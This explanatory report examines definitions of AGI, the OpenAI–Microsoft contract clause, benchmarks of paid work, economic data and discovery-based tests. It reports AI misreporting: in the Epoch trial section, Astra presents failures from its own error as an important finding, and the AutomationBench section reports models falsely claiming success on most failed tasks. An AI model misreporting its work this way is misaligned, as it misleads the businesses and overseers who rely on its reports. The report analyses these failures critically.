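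### Prices and the changing set of valuable work

Automation also changes the market value of the work it takes over. Suppose the system in the invented economy does the writing, accounts and programming at a tenth of the old price. If customers buy the same amount as before, their weekly spending on this work falls from $15,000 to $1,500. The work's share of all spending falls from 37.5% to about 6%, so by this measure the system covers far less of the economy than before anyone used it.

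Customers may buy more at the lower price. If they buy ten times as much, the share stays at 37.5%, and if they buy more than that, it rises. The price of other work may change too. Cheap programming could lead to many more software companies, which would compete for the same managers and push up their pay.

A tester could avoid this by fixing the list of tasks and their weights in a particular year, much as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation, though the charter does not name a year. A list based on 2018 wages would give stable results but would gradually fill with work nobody needs. An up-to-date list has the problem that Wang found in definitions based on what only people can do. Each success shrinks the set, so a system could improve for decades and never reach "most".

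### Other standards based on work

Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". According to MIRI, he first required programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He then required only that they be able to automate those jobs, partly because many of the jobs would disappear, as buggy-whip making had. The sample occupations in his lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a system with no body would fail part of his test.

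MIRI suggested running the test with an agreed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all. But it argued that an unusually skilled person might pass nearly any one of the exams after a lifetime of training for it, and that an AGI should be able to train itself much faster. As with the bar exam, though, passing would not be enough to show that a machine could do the job.

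In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which resembles a trial period at work. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

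Developers don't know the work in advance, so they can't tune their models to it as they can to a published set of questions. The test also includes learning on the job, which the charter leaves out. But Ng doesn't specify how many judges or kinds of work a machine must face. A machine that passed as a call-centre operator might fail as a bookkeeper, so a single pass wouldn't show that it could do "any intellectual task that a human can", the definition of AGI he considers reasonable. He expects a test to deflate hype and would be pleased if every current system failed.

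In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. He told Bloomberg that the original Turing test does not show whether a system can plan over long periods (reported in Fortune, 2023). Running a shop requires such planning, as well as choosing products and dealing with suppliers.

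Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objected that most people would fail the test and so would not count as intelligent either. An AI could also pass by luck. If a company started 1,000 AI shops and ten of them made $1 million, it could publicize only the ten. The result also depends on competition, since a tenfold return requires spotting something that other sellers have missed. If every seller had the same AI, the AI might no longer pass, even though its abilities had not changed.

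OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set a far larger sum. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarises reporting by The Information, their agreement combined wording like the charter's with a requirement that the systems generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors. That was the most those investors could earn, so the figure was based on the company's finances, not on any level of ability.

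The limit could also rise automatically. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo that gave the company a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. The target would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by another 20% a year. Four 20% increases alone would bring it to about $191 billion. If the threshold for AGI followed the investors' limit, it would roughly double in four years for reasons unrelated to AI.

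Profit is a poor sign of generality. A company could earn $100 billion from advertisements around a mediocre chatbot, while the maker of a highly capable model might earn nothing because its rivals sold equally good ones at cost. The reported wording required only "the ability to generate" the profits, which raises the question of who would judge that ability before the company earned them.

### The definition as a contract term

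Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" in return (OpenAI, 2019). The two companies therefore needed to know where "pre-AGI" ended. Their contract became public in 2026 during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the charter's definition almost word for word, but with the singular "a highly autonomous system".

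Under OpenAI's rules, the board of its nonprofit would decide whether a system was AGI. In 2023 the board had six members, including Brockman. Microsoft's licences would not cover any system that the board decided was AGI. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*, the law professor Anthony Casey called the arrangement "unusual" but saw no legal obstacle to it. He thought a "big dispute" was possible because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

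Reports differ on whether Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft had access through 2030 unless the board declared AGI, but a source in The Decoder's summary said that Microsoft would keep its access either way. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

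The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. A positive finding would have had several effects:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
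- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface, would end.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel found, but OpenAI still had a good deal to gain from a finding of AGI, and Microsoft had a good deal to lose. The announcement did not name the experts or explain how the companies would choose them. It also specified no tests, so the panel would presumably have had to decide which humans to compare the system with and how to measure "most".

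In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the procedure still stood. Two months later they signed a new agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence for models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took this to mean that the clause had ended. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the rights to research methods, so part of the clause may survive in the full contract. But the payments no longer depend on it, so Brockman's remark in September that he thought AGI had arrived didn't change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

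In nearly seven years, the companies never put the definition to use. They tried relying on a board's decision, a sum of money and a panel's decision, and ended up using dates. Vague terms can work in contracts, and courts regularly decide what counts as "reasonable" notice or care. But judges have many earlier cases to guide them on those terms, and there were none for AGI. The trial about OpenAI's mission also avoided the issue, and The Information reports that the judge reassured the jury that "this isn’t a technical case".

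This history is good evidence that the charter's wording alone can't settle a dispute between parties with opposite interests. It is weaker evidence that nobody could apply the definition, since the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for example, gained the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. A panel could probably have reached a defensible verdict if the contract had included a weighted list of occupations, a comparison group of workers, a required success rate and a cost limit. Negotiating those terms might have been harder than agreeing on a date.

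### Ability and use

The case for a work-based standard is that jobs demand abilities no test designer would think to include. An office assistant, for example, has to notice that two meetings clash and that the manager who requested both won't want to be told by email. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, amistrongeryet asks whether an AI can "hold down a job". Employers also have a strong reason to notice failure, because it costs them money. And most people who ask how close AGI is are worried about work, so a definition based on it is relevant to their decisions about training and careers.

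Nilsson's test does not settle when AI will have a major economic impact, although Foresight Institute's *AI* says it does and counts this as another advantage of the test. A hospital may have a system that prescribes as well as its doctors and still be unable to use it, because the law requires a doctor's signature. Insurance, old software and customers who want to talk to a person can also delay automation for years after a machine can do the work.

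Critics can therefore object that work-based standards confuse how intelligent an AI is with how widely it is used. Huxiu's commentator describes an AI that banks and hospitals can no longer operate without, though it never passed any accepted test of AGI, and a laboratory's model that passes every test but is not used by any organisation. A measure based on revenue or jobs replaced would favour the first, although the second may be far more intelligent.

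Doing a job well may not require much general intelligence either. MIRI's example is Google's self-driving car, which a researcher in the 1960s might have taken as a sign of AGI. Much of the car's success came from preparation, because Google had already mapped almost every road and car park in the country. Chollet makes a similar complaint that developers can give a system skill at a task without making it more generally intelligent. A definition that counts only results can't distinguish that kind of skill from general intelligence.

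The objection about deployment applies most strongly to the profit threshold and Suleyman's test, because both depend on what a market will pay. It hardly affects Ng's test or the later version of Nilsson's, which measure what a machine can do when someone tries it. The charter's "outperform" could refer to either market results or ability, but ability makes more sense in a definition of intelligence. A standard based on ability can't leave the judging to employers and customers, so someone has to choose the jobs, set the work and grade it.

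## Tests of paid work and changes in the economy

Testing a work-based definition of AGI requires choosing jobs, setting tasks and grading the results. Several groups have done this since 2025, with widely different results. In late 2026 the best system completed nearly half of the professional tasks in one test, while in another, none of six leading models completed any task to the standard the testers expect of their own staff.

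### Documents and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of paid work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, then chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. An expert takes seven hours on average to complete a task.

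Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work by people and models, usually spending over an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess which was which, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. On the 220 tasks OpenAI has released, they rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better, the highest score in the first round. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The company left GDPval out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra.

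Ties count in the model's favour, so a score of 50% would not mean that a model equals a professional. If two equally good experts tied on 20% of tasks, each would win 40% and score 60%. The score also records only which product the expert grader preferred, so a well-presented report may win despite an expensive mistake. Pairs of human graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

GDPval's requests include all the context a worker needs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. They excluded tasks that depend on communication between people, unwritten knowledge, personal data or proprietary software.

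*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, in 23 fields, that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare an agent's submission with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. GPT-5 scored 1.7%, although it had just scored 57% on the ten-ability definition of AGI. Dan Hendrycks is an author of both that definition and this test. Poor quality accounted for 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete or malformed work for 35.7%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published that month, gives about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

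The models of 2025 performed close to the level of professionals on GDPval but were nearly useless on the Remote Labor Index. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer and often required working files for design or animation software, so they were probably harder for a model that mostly writes text and code.

### Office work with strict grading

AutomationBench tests routine office work in a simulated company. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, based its tasks on workflows that customers of the automation company Zapier had found difficult to set up. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, and use simulated versions of 47 applications. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one of them:

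1. A message tells the agent that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp. The agent must record the win and notify the right team.
2. The customer database lists three companies called Meridian something. The right deal is worth €120,000.
3. A spreadsheet has two exchange rates, and the newer one, 1.30, makes the deal worth $156,000. Another sheet has an old and a new category for the customer.
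4. The rules about whom to notify are in an email. Because the customer is now in the "Enterprise" category, the agent should write to the executive team.
5. The customer's parent company has an urgent support case open, so a second team needs the same details.

A program then checks the company's records and outgoing mail. The agent passes only if it updated the right deal, sent both emails with the right details, and did not notify any of three wrong teams.

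The best model in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 9.9% of the hidden tasks. Astra passed 41.4% in September. By December the top scores in the six departments ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Google's Gemini 4 models led in every department except human resources.

These percentages don't measure what share of office work a model can do. Shepard and Salimans had models generate the tasks, then made the easy ones harder with tricks they knew would confuse current models. On a separate set of simple workflows, even the small Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. Hints about where to look raised small models' scores on the regular tasks to between 80% and 100%, so the main difficulty is finding the relevant information. Zapier publishes no human score. Developers can train models on the 600 practice tasks it publishes, and part of the improvement since April may come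 from practice on this kind of task.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of professions, with over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, collected with the help of more than 250 industry experts. An agent might lay out a circuit board, simulate how plastic fills a mould, or work out legal fees from a billing register. Programs compare the result with a hidden reference answer. This test has no published human score either.

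OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on this test. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, shows on its leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, that this figure includes partial credit and that Astra fully completed 34.2% of the tasks. In what appears to be the hardest group, Astra passed 10.5% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 15.8%. Sun and colleagues had reported an average below 1% on the hardest tier, across mainstream models and harnesses.

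Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses a revised set of 122 tasks, gives the first Astra a pass rate of 42.6%, eight points higher than before. The model had not changed, so the increase presumably came from the new tasks or the way the testers ran the model. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads the revised version with 47.5%, slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 with 46.9%, although Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as the first Astra on freelance projects.

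### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The testers scored each result against the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have needed revision or been unacceptable if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced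 a chart too cluttered to read easily.

The November round included newer models, but the overall result was the same. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Models also tended to prefer their own work to better human work, which is worrying for any company that wants to use one model to check another's output.

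The result understates what the models can do. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch had already dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. A tester who drops the tasks that models can do will keep finding that they can't do the rest. Eleven tasks at one research group are also a small sample, but they come closer than the other tests to what an employer needs to know, because the people who set and graded the work know what they would accept.

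Hong and colleagues think their results may explain why AI has had less effect on the economy than people would expect from its test scores. If a person has to find and fix the mistakes in every result, an AI that scores 65% may save little time. They expect a much larger effect as AI reaches 100% on more tasks.

AI can save time well before that point if its work is quick to check. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to do a task and one hour to check a model's attempt, and does the task from scratch if the attempt fails. If the model succeeds with probability p, the expected time is 1 + 7(1 − p) hours. At a success rate of 48%, that is 4.6 hours, a saving of about a third. If the success rate is below one in seven (about 14%), trying the model first wastes time on average. On these assumptions, the freelance agents of October 2025 would have wasted their users' time, while Fable 5.2 would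 save them some. Mistakes like Astra's output limit weaken this argument, because finding them may take almost as long as doing the experiment properly.

### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can handle by how long they take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For each agent, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

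A longer task lowers the predicted chance of success. If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. Those two figures give k ≈ 0.53, which lets us work out horizons for stricter requirements.

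| Required success rate | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | about 14 minutes |
| 95% | about 3 minutes |
| 99% | about 9 seconds |

The last three rows are calculated from the curve, not measured. METR explains that a reliable 99% figure would need many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could distort it. The nine-second figure is therefore unreliable. The table does show that reliability improves slowly as tasks get shorter, so a fairly small increase in the required success rate cuts the horizon from a long working day to an hour.

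An agent with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely delegate the first group if they could identify it, but the average success rate doesn't help them do that.

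The human completion times are another weak point. The professionals were new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks someone who knew the project would be faster. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the task length at which people become as reliable as the agent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's testers did. The absurd number in the title shows how sensitive these comparisons are to such assumptions.

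METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test no longer distinguishes well between the strongest models. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

### Astra's puzzle score and its work scores

Astra's results look inconsistent when placed together.

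| Test | Astra's result | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | 99.9% | efficiency at new puzzle games, compared with ordinary people |
| Epoch's staff work | 65% | average share of Epoch's requirements met, with no task fully acceptable |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | office tasks completed without an error |
| Agents' Last Exam, first version | 34.2% | professional tasks fully completed |
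| Remote Labor Index | about 21% | projects at least as good as a freelancer's |

Different human standards explain part of the difference. ARC Prize chose games that ordinary people could finish, while most of the work tests use specialist tasks, such as routing a circuit board, which a typical ARC-AGI-3 player could not do either. The percentages are also on different scales, so they don't show that Astra is five times better at games than at freelancing. But the human standard doesn't explain the result on AutomationBench, where many tasks need only patience and careful reading. The games lack at least four features of ordinary work.

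**Vague goals.** At work, a customer may not know what to ask for, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 game has a set goal that the player must discover. The game confirms when the player reaches that goal. In a tax test described in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that both dates would qualify for a large tax exemption, but failed to mention that she would lose the exemption if the sale was delayed past August 2027. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones.

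A game takes minutes, but a freelance project can take a week, and a misunderstanding on the first day can spoil the rest of the work. Length can't be the whole explanation, because a careful office worker could probably do the Meridian task in under half an hour, and Astra failed most tasks in that test. Agents have also sustained much longer projects when the goal was exact, as in the C compiler experiment.

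The games don't involve other people, and the work tests barely measure how an agent deals with them. An agent in AutomationBench can't ask questions, and GDPval leaves out communication. This could make the scores too low, because the agent can't ask which Meridian the manager meant, as a good employee would. It could also make them too high, because the agents never have to deal with a manager who changes her mind or two departments that want different things.

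Mistakes at work can do lasting harm in a way that a wrong move in a game does not. For example, a confidential email sent to the wrong customer can't be taken back. Most tests give a harmful result the same score of zero as an unfinished one. On AutomationBench, a false claim of success accompanied 72% of Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Two agents can get the same score on a benchmark that counts only completed tasks, even if one admits its failures and the other reports most of them as successes. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks, saves $20 on each success, and loses $50 each time it believes a false report of success. If the agent completes 60 tasks and the company believes its false reports on 32 of the other 40, the company saves $1,200 but loses $1,600, for a net loss of $400. If the agent completed the same 60 tasks but admitted every failure,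 the company would come out $1,200 ahead.

### What firms, profits and revenue show

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole accounts department depends on agents. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* gives a better idea of how heavily AI is used. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

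However, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Neither fact shows that users get more done. People may use a cheap tool often because they enjoy it or because their employer tells them to.

Profits have changed less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. This could mean that AI is not very useful, but competition could produce the same result. If every accountancy firm halves its costs and then cuts its prices to keep clients, the clients save money and the firms' profits barely change. The survey also relies on managers' opinions, and few companies can separate the effect of AI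 from everything else that happened that year.

Laboratory revenue is better evidence that customers find something valuable. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* reports that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Some of this money comes from consumers, and some from companies running trials they may abandon.

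$50 billion is less than 2% of what workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn in the US alone. But revenue can be a poor measure of how much work AI does, because the work may be very cheap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna completed a quarter of the tasks in the first version of *Agents' Last Exam* at an estimated cost of $21 for the entire run, which might be less than a professional charges for half an hour.

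Averages over the whole economy could also hide large effects in a few industries. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from fields where the best models earn back their high cost, such as chip design, finance and software. Their test covers 11 such fields, and the best model scored only 12% when they released the test in November. If they are right, a test based on each sector's share of the economy will be a poor guide to where AI revenue comes from. Such a test would still suit a definition of AGI that requires a system to do "most" work.

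### Employment and controlled trials

The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, cited in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The drop came more from companies not hiring than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

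The timing is a problem for that explanation. In April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old and few companies had done more than experiment with it. Interest rates had risen sharply over the previous year, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may well have added to the fall later. Researchers would need to compare occupations with similar exposure to interest rates but different exposure to AI to separate these causes.

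Call centres provide stronger evidence. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global employment in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. Moving jobs abroad can't easily explain a global decline, but better websites and apps might reduce calls without any recent AI. The decline is also small for work that people have long expected chatbots to take over, and the Philippine industry association reports that its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

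Controlled trials avoid many of these problems because researchers assign AI use at random. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

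The trial is weak evidence about the effect of AI on programming in 2026, because coding agents have improved greatly since then and programmers have learned to use them. Its participants were also experts working on familiar code, where an assistant helps least. METR's follow-up, described in February 2026, suggested a speed-up, but many programmers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the follow-up may have underestimated the benefit.

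### Slow adoption or misleading tests

Slow adoption is one explanation for why AI has not had a larger effect on profits and jobs, even though it does so well on tests of paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. They think tests show what AI can do earlier than economic statistics do.

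The other explanation is that the tests overstate what AI can do. Sun and colleagues call the gap "largely an evaluation problem", because common tests don't measure sustained performance on valuable work. Even the better tests cover little of the economy. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published by Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, matched 29 benchmarks to official lists of jobs. Only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions, and coverage of healthcare and teaching was especially thin.

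Misleading tests explain companies' small gains from the models of 2025 better than slow adoption does. Those models nearly equalled professionals on GDPval but completed 2.5% of freelance projects, so companies could hardly have gained much from them. Slow adoption has become more plausible since then, because scores on strict tests have risen much faster than a large company can reorganise itself. Fable 5.2 set its record on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026, three months after McKinsey published its survey, so the survey could not have measured that model's effect on profits.

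The two explanations also overlap. A bank that can't trust an agent's reports of success has to build its own checks before using the agent. The delay looks like slow adoption, but it results from a weakness in the agent.

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

- **Old models over time.** If companies kept gaining more from the same model for years after its release, adoption must have been the bottleneck. If gains stopped until a better model arrived, capability was the more likely limit.
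- **Markets with few barriers.** A client can replace a freelancer without changing the law or retraining a department. If the tests are accurate, human freelancers should lose work first in the fields where agents score best. If they keep their work and prices there, the tests probably miss something clients care about.
- **Random trials inside companies.** A company could give agents to half of its teams, chosen at random, and measure finished work after counting the time spent on checking and repairs. Large gains among the teams with agents would favour slow adoption as the explanation for small gains elsewhere.
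- **Unedited work.** Testers could take a random sample of last month's requests to a department, with all their missing details, and have an agent and an employee do each one. A much lower score than on GDPval or AutomationBench would show how far tidy tasks overstate ability.

The trial inside companies would be the most persuasive, but it would have to last long enough for people to change how they work. A six-week trial might show no benefit from a technology that needs a year of reorganisation, and we couldn't tell from the result whether the technology didn't help or the companies needed more time.

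## AGI as the ability to make new discoveries

Some definitions of AGI are based on the ability to make new discoveries rather than the ability to do paid work. Most jobs don't require discoveries, so a system could do nearly all paid work without adding to human knowledge. These definitions were hard to test until 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous conjectures that people had failed to prove.

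### Three definitions

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her objection into a test in 2001. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces something, such as a story or a proof.
2. It can do so again, which rules out a hardware fault.
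3. Its designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it did so from its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

In 2001 designers wrote most of a program's rules by hand, so an output they couldn't explain would have been remarkable. The designers of a language model can't trace most of its outputs through billions of weights, including its mistakes and mediocre writing. Almost any model passes if the designers have to give a detailed explanation, but perhaps none ever will if they can just say "it learned this from its training data". The result therefore depends as much on what the designers know as on what the machine can create. People can't take the test because nobody designed them.

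In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett treats intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an artificial scientist. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires such a system to use existing scientific knowledge, form hypotheses, design and run experiments, interpret the results and revise its theories, with a stated degree of autonomy.

Most people make small discoveries by experiment. Someone whose lamp won't light may try the bulb in another lamp, then try another bulb in the first one. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Almost everyone would qualify as a scientist if their ideas only had to be new to them. Requiring ideas that are new in history would exclude most well-educated adults, and an AGI would need abilities that people don't normally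 have.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a harder test still, in which a developer would train a model only on knowledge from before relativity and see whether it could derive the theory. Nearly all the physicists of Einstein's day would have failed, although they had the same evidence as he did, so the test can't set a minimum for human-level intelligence. A pass would be impressive evidence of one ability, but a machine that rediscovered relativity could still be unable to do everyday tasks such as arranging a meeting.

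The difficulty of the test also depends on the theory. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had published much of the mathematics of special relativity, so a model's training data could include it. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, required a larger step beyond earlier work.

### Enforcing a historical cut-off

The developer has to train a new model on old text, because a modern model told to pretend that it is 1904 would still have the answer in its weights. Later knowledge can still get into the new model. Scanned books may have modern prefaces or the wrong date in the catalogue. Developers also usually train a model to follow instructions after its main training, and examples written by modern people or modern models would introduce modern ideas.

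The test questions can also reveal part of the answer. A tester who asks what would follow if everyone measured the same speed of light has supplied one of Einstein's two postulates. Testers can look for leaks in the training data by asking the model about later events, but a model that fails questions about the First World War might still have been trained on a footnote about curved space.

Researchers have built models of this kind, mainly to study how people in the past wrote and thought. A team that included the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced one family, Ranke-4B, in December 2025. Its earliest cut-off is 1913, after Einstein published special relativity but before he completed general relativity. But the models have only 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 80 billion tokens, while leading models are trained on many trillions. If Ranke-4B failed to derive general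 relativity, we couldn't tell whether language models lack the ability or this one was too small. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1915 to train a much better one.

A tester can avoid these problems by giving a current system a question that nobody has answered. The system's training data can't contain the answer, though it may contain most of the ideas needed to find it.

### Four kinds of achievement

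People use "discovery" for at least four different achievements:

- **Solving a stated problem.** Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem more than 350 years after Fermat had stated it.
- **Finding a new method.** Georg Cantor's diagonal argument showed that some infinite sets are larger than others, and mathematicians have reused it on many unrelated problems.
- **Posing a fruitful question.** In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about prime numbers that occupied mathematicians for the next 167 years.
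- **Forming a new concept.** Évariste Galois's idea of a group let mathematicians describe symmetries of equations that they had previously had no good way to discuss.

A single piece of work can include several of these. Solving a stated problem is by far the easiest to test, because someone has already said what would count as success. The planned ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test for new ideas as well, though much smaller ones than Cantor's.

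### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula gives about 38,000 too many. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the hypothesis implies the estimate is always close to the true count. For one trillion, the hypothesis guarantees an error below about 1.1 million.

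Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to complex numbers. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every value of s at which the function is zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, so that these values all lie on one vertical line.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into three stages:

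1. The proof puts a ceiling on certain weighted sums over the primes. The sums stay below it throughout very long stretches of numbers, and there are such stretches however far out one looks.
2. A zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in these sums that is incompatible with the ceiling, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeta function is symmetrical about the line, so a zero on the left would have a partner on the right. All the zeros must therefore be on the line.

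Most of the difficulty is in the first stage, which is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The method relies on counting a zero several times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so it can have at most ten points where it vanishes ten times over. Checking for repeated zeros involves taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. The new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another.

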